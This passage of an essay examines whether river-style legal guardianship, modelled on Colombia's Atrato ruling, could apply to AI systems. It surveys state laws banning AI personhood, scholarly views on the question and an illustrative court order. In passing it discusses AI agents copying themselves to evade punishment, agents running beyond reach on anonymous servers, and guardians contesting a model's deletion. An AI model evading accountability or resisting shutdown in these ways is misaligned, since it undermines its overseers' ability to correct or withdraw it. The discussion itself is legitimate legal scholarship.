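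Ohio deals with AI and the rights of nature in separate measures. House Bill 469 covers only AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from marrying, owning property or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). In April 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* listed the bill as in committee, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed an Ohio bill as pending in late June. An earlier Ohio law stops local governments from adopting rights of nature, according to Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*.

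Missouri's *HB 2286*, a 2026 House bill, follows Utah's list almost item for item. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review also counts North Dakota among the states with a ban, but Liebman shows that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".

These laws block what Gellers considers the most open route to personhood for machines, a judge deciding that society needs a new kind of legal person. Gellers warned that leaving this decision to unelected judges could look undemocratic, and in Idaho and Utah elected legislators have now made it. Liebman, who runs an animal justice programme, objects that on the dominant legal theory almost anything can be a person if the law gives it rights or duties, so granting personhood to companies but not to rivers is a political choice.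 If so, legislators are also free to refuse personhood.

A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute such as Utah's, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it argues that these laws close the question permanently. Until Utah's legislature repeals its statute, a state judge persuaded by the Atrato court's reasoning could not use it to make the Great Salt Lake or a robot a legal person.

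## Could a guardianship like the river's work for an AI system?

More than forty years before the Atrato ruling, Stone (1972) proposed in *Should Trees Have Standing?* that a friend of a forest or stream who thought it was in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian for it. He borrowed the procedure from the law on adults who can no longer manage their own affairs. An environmental group, for example, could become the guardian of land threatened by a strip mine, inspect the land and sue in its name.

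Stone also set out what it takes to hold rights. Some public body must be willing to review actions that seem to violate the right, and the entity must pass three tests:

1. The entity can bring lawsuits in its own name, through a guardian if necessary.
2. When a court decides whether to grant relief, it counts the injury to the entity itself.
3. The relief benefits the entity.

Stone imagines a polluter that does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year but only $3,000 of damage to the landowners who sue. If stopping would cost more than $3,000, the polluter can pay the landowners and keep polluting, and the stream gets nothing. A stream that passed the tests could recover the cost of its own repair.

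The Atrato passes the first and third tests, since guardians represent it and the clean-up is for its benefit. It passes the second less clearly, because the court found violations only of people's rights. None of the tests requires a mind, so an AI system could pass them if a court or legislature allowed it. Stone suggested in a footnote that readers could extend his analysis to "humanoids, computers, and so forth".

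In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) identifies that footnote as the first place a legal thinker raised the question. He asks whether an AI could be a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit, and imagines the change in three stages. At first, a program picks investments and makes payments while a human trustee makes the main decisions. Later, people who set up trusts tell the trustee to follow the program's advice, because trusts do worse when humans override it. Finally, someone does away with the human trustee, perhaps to save the fee or prevent embezzlement.

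Solum considers two objections to an AI serving as a trustee: that it could not pay compensation or be punished if it failed in its duties, and that some trusts need judgments beyond its ability. He doesn't think being owned rules an AI out, because shareholders own companies and companies can be trustees.

A trustee has duties to a beneficiary, whereas the Atrato is the beneficiary of its guardianship. Solum sees an obvious reason to give a tree rights that guardians can enforce: to protect the tree. He finds the reason for giving it duties less obvious, though he suggests that making a tree liable for falling branches might prompt someone to have it trimmed. An AI system could need protection and also have duties to other people, a combination the Colombian court did not have to consider.

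### A river makes no requests

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) mention the Atrato while arguing that river personhood is a poor model for advanced AI. They divide legal persons into two kinds. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, for practical reasons and can change or remove their rights. It recognises non-fictional persons, such as human beings, because of what they already are, and cannot take away their most basic rights.

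They class river persons as fictional. In their account, the legal person is a body of people with rights and duties concerning the river, while the river remains an object. This works because the river "does not need to be an actual person in its own right". Nobody is seeking to marry it or free it from slavery, and it does not ask for either. Their account differs slightly from the Atrato judgment, in which the court recognised the river itself as the subject of rights and treated the guardians as its representatives, but the river makes no requests on either account.

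A future AI system might make such requests, and people might make them on its behalf. Alexander and colleagues see three main problems with fictional personhood in that case:

- The new legal person would be a company-like body with control over the AI, which would itself remain an object. They compare a grandfather with his art supply business. He can run the business because he is already a person, but an AI system would have no legal right to run anything.
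- Courts and legislators could withdraw the rights. A right not to be a slave is worth little if the state can cancel it.
- Fictional persons lack some of the rights that would matter most, such as liberty.

They also consider a guardianship in which officers must listen to the AI and comply with its requests, but they argue that the law would still treat the AI as an object that cannot speak. There is also no long cultural relationship with AI, like the one between river peoples and their rivers, from which to work out the guardians' duties.

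Alexander and colleagues would keep today's AI systems as legal objects, but they tentatively favour non-fictional personhood for a limited class of future systems with human-like abilities. Their aim is to keep the law consistent, and they don't assume that such systems will have feelings. Their argument depends on a prediction that people will come to treat some machines as partners and equals. If that doesn't happen, there will be much less pressure for full personhood.

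*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble for different purposes. It rejects the choice between person and thing. Its two models are a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay for the harm it causes, and the Whanganui River, to which people have duties. An AI agent that earns money for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies might need the ship's responsibilities. An AI built from a dead grandmother's diaries and messages might, after decades with a family, have a place in the family's life something like the river's.

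Leibo and colleagues think the law allows lawsuits against a ship itself so that there is always someone to sue. Alexander and colleagues reply that such a lawsuit only lets a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown. They also argue that partial personhood mixes two incompatible kinds of status.

Leibo and colleagues have the better argument for a status that consists only of protections. The Atrato already has such a status, and Colombian courts have used the idea again. The objection is stronger for an AI that could argue its own case, because a guardian free to ignore it would be hard to distinguish from an owner.

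### An Atrato order for an AI model

Suppose a court in a country that doesn't ban AI personhood adapted the Atrato ruling's fourth order for a commercial AI model. The right-hand column is invented.

| The Atrato's fourth order | Illustrative order for an AI model |
|---|---|
| The river, its basin and its tributaries are a subject of rights | The model's weights, every copy of them and every running instance are a subject of rights |
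| The rights are to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration | The developer must prevent needless abuse, preserve the weights, maintain the model and reverse unjustified damage |
| The government and the ethnic communities represent the river jointly | A public body and a representative of the people most affected represent the model jointly |
| Each side chooses a guardian within one month | Each side chooses a guardian within one month |
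| The guardians form a commission with expert advisers within three months | The guardians form a commission with researchers who are independent of the developer and can inspect its training records |

A guardianship for an AI system would first have to define the ward, meaning the entity in the guardian's care. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The developer can copy them and run many instances at once, each in a different conversation. If the ward is the weights, a cruel conversation doesn't harm it, because ordinary use leaves the weights unchanged. If each instance is a ward, the guardian has an enormous number of short-lived wards, and cutting off an abusive conversation might end the instance that needed protection.

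Stone faced a similar problem with water, where one court might appoint a guardian for a stream and another for the whole river system, and both might sue the same polluter. He suggested giving priority to the guardian of the largest ward under serious threat. The illustrative order also chooses the largest ward, but that ward's parts can have conflicting interests. For example, retraining might benefit future instances while replacing the present version.

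Leibo and colleagues focus on long-running agents that remember past interactions, not on the underlying models. Such an agent is probably a better candidate for guardianship than a model because it has a continuing history that someone could damage. Alexander and colleagues note that lawmakers can stipulate what a fictional person's status covers. That would settle the boundary for legal purposes, but it would also determine which events count as harm.

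It is also unclear who would take the place of the Atrato communities. Those communities could go to court because the mining had violated their own rights, and their knowledge of the river made them credible guardians. A model's regular users may be fond of it, but they are customers, and what they want from the model may not be good for it. Leibo and colleagues warn that developers decide how human-like a system seems and have commercial reasons to encourage attachment. A developer could therefore help create the group that claims to speak for its model. An independent charity would avoid that problem but would lack the communities' personal stake.

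The guardians would need a way to know the model's interests. Stone addressed the same problem for nature with the example of his lawn, which turns yellow and loses its spring when it needs water. He thought this was clearer evidence than government lawyers have of whether "the United States" wants to appeal a case. A river's guardians can also compare its current condition with its condition before the dredges came.

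A model's answers provide much more detail than the condition of a lawn, but they are harder to interpret. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, estimated a 15 to 20% probability that it was conscious. Different training could change that figure without changing whether the model has experiences, so the guardians would need other evidence as well. Alexander and colleagues point out that developers design a system's architecture, and that researchers can check it against many leading theories of consciousness. This is why the illustrative order gives the advisers access to training records.

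Restoration is technically easier for a model than for a river. Stone lists dredging, restocking with fish and washing out impurities as ways to restore a polluted stream, whereas a developer that has kept a model's old weights can restore an earlier version exactly. Choosing which version to restore is the difficult part. If the developer retrained the model because it had been helping people commit fraud, restoring the earlier version would bring back that fault. The order could therefore require the developer to reverse only changes that the commission found both harmful and unjustified.

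Finally, guardians need funding, and the Atrato's have had little. A fee on the developer, paid into a court-controlled fund, would give an AI's guardians an income without making them the developer's employees. The model could not pay them itself under a status like the Atrato's, which includes no power to own property.

Alexander and colleagues describe a pilot in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude incentives to cooperate and donated to a charity of its choice. They suggest that property could also matter here, because assets in Claude's own name could make such offers more reliable.

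### When the ward causes harm

Rivers can cause harm, for example by flooding a village, but they don't sign contracts or trade shares. AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and Leibo and colleagues see no technical obstacle to one that trades shares from accounts it controls. The court gave the Atrato no duties, so the river's legal status doesn't settle who pays when such an agent ruins someone.

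Making the guardian pay would discourage people from taking the job. If the guardian doesn't pay, the victim needs someone else to sue. Leibo and colleagues warn that an owner or guardian could deny having controlled or foreseen the agent's decision. They suggest a remedy from Roman law, the *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner let a slave use for business. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Similarly, the law could require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance before it operates. This limit would appeal to owners, but victims could lose far more than the fund contains.

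Punishing the agent itself is also difficult because it might copy itself and carry on under a new identity, much as a dishonest trader closes an indebted company and opens another. Leibo and colleagues therefore discuss compulsory registration, which would let a court withdraw an agent's right to do business.

They also argue that guardianship fails when the guardian disappears and leaves an "orphan" AI. A public office could take over as guardian, as the state does for children without parents, but it might not be able to find or stop an AI agent running on anonymous servers.

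Alexander and colleagues observe that legal personhood for an AI need not release its maker from liability. Employers can be liable for what their employees do, and parents for what their children do. The safest arrangement is probably for the guardian to represent the AI's interests while the developer or operator remains liable for the harm the AI causes.

The powers of an AI's guardian would still need a limit that isn't needed for the Atrato's guardians, because a developer may have to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. Alexander and colleagues compare such a withdrawal with a car recall, which becomes harder if the product has basic rights. They think a pause might do an AI no lasting harm, since the AI can resume later. If so, an order could allow an emergency shutdown first and let the guardian contest permanent deletion afterwards.

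### The developer as guardian

The Atrato ruling made a ministry that had failed the river one of its guardians. Stone had warned against relying on the state in this way. The US Department of the Interior already looked after public land, but he argued that an outside guardian would be "especially valuable" because the department had several goals to balance and many interest groups to satisfy. Courts can remove a guardian who has a conflict of interest. But a river has no human beneficiary to watch its guardian, so Stone suggested supervision by the attorney general, as with charities.

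A developer acting as guardian would have the ministry's practical advantages, since it has the staff, technical knowledge and access to the model. But its conflict of interest would be worse, because it sells the model's work and would lose money from any limit on the model's use. It also trains the model, so it can change the model's answers about its own treatment, whereas outsiders can check a flattering report from the Colombian ministry by testing the river's water.

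Developers currently decide for themselves how far to protect their models. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models from 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the ban to extreme cases with "no discernible purpose". According to Goa, the ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction, and testing and research. Anthropic enforces it with a tool that lets a model end a conversation as a last resort. The company first gave this tool to two Claude models in August 2025 and has published no figures on how often the models use it.

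By Stone's tests, the policy gives Claude very little. Nobody can sue in Claude's name, and Anthropic decides which injuries count. The model does get the relief, because the abuse stops. The policy applies to users, so it does not restrict how Anthropic trains, alters or retires its models. Anthropic still does more than the law requires, because the law treats AI systems as objects.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, rejects the idea that AI could be conscious. If he is right, an AI system would have no welfare for a guardian to protect. That alone would not rule out a status like the Atrato's, because the river isn't conscious either. But the court had other reasons to protect the river, which is full of living things and supports communities. Giving a commercial AI model a similar status would require a comparable reason.

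Suleyman has also publicly called work on model welfare dangerous. One possible danger is that a model that learned in training that its welfare mattered would be harder to control. That would count more against this kind of training than against guardianship, because an outside guardian could inspect records and question a developer without anyone teaching the model to defend itself. Suleyman's employer sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, as Anthropic does.

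### Children and adults who lack capacity

Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons in their own right from those that are persons only through other people's actions. A newborn baby is a person in its own right, yet it can't hire a lawyer or sign a contract, so adults must act for it. A ward therefore doesn't have to be a legal fiction, even if the ward is an AI.

A child's guardianship is a closer model for AI than a river's because children talk, act and sometimes cause harm. A guardian should listen to a child without treating every wish as final, and knows that upbringing has influenced those wishes. The guardianship ends when the child grows up. For an adult who has lost capacity, a court appoints a guardian based on evidence, and can replace the guardian or end the arrangement. An AI's guardianship could be reviewed in a similar way, and the system could take over some decisions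 if it proved able to make them. That would partly answer the worry that a guardian would permanently keep an AI in the position of an object.

A guardian would have less to go on in judging what an AI system needs or wants than in judging this for a child or an adult who has lost capacity. Adults were once children and have a fair idea of what children need. An adult who has lost capacity may have left a will or letters, or may have friends who remember what they wanted. A model has no earlier wishes that formed independently of its training. Whoever controls a model can also copy it, rewrite its memories or sell its services to millions of customers at once, which parents can't do with a child.

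Courts can usually assume that a child or an incapacitated adult has interests. Stone describes a case in which it was disputed whether the ward had any. In late 1971 a New York judge appointed a law professor named Byrn as guardian of an unrelated foetus due for abortion, so that he could sue on behalf of all foetuses in the same position in the city's municipal hospitals. Stone considered this more radical than appointing a guardian for a lake, because the foetus already had a traditional guardian, its mother, and she had made her decision. Similarly, a campaigner who asked to become the guardian of a company's AI model would be asking a judge to overrule the party already in charge before anyone had established that the model had interests to protect.
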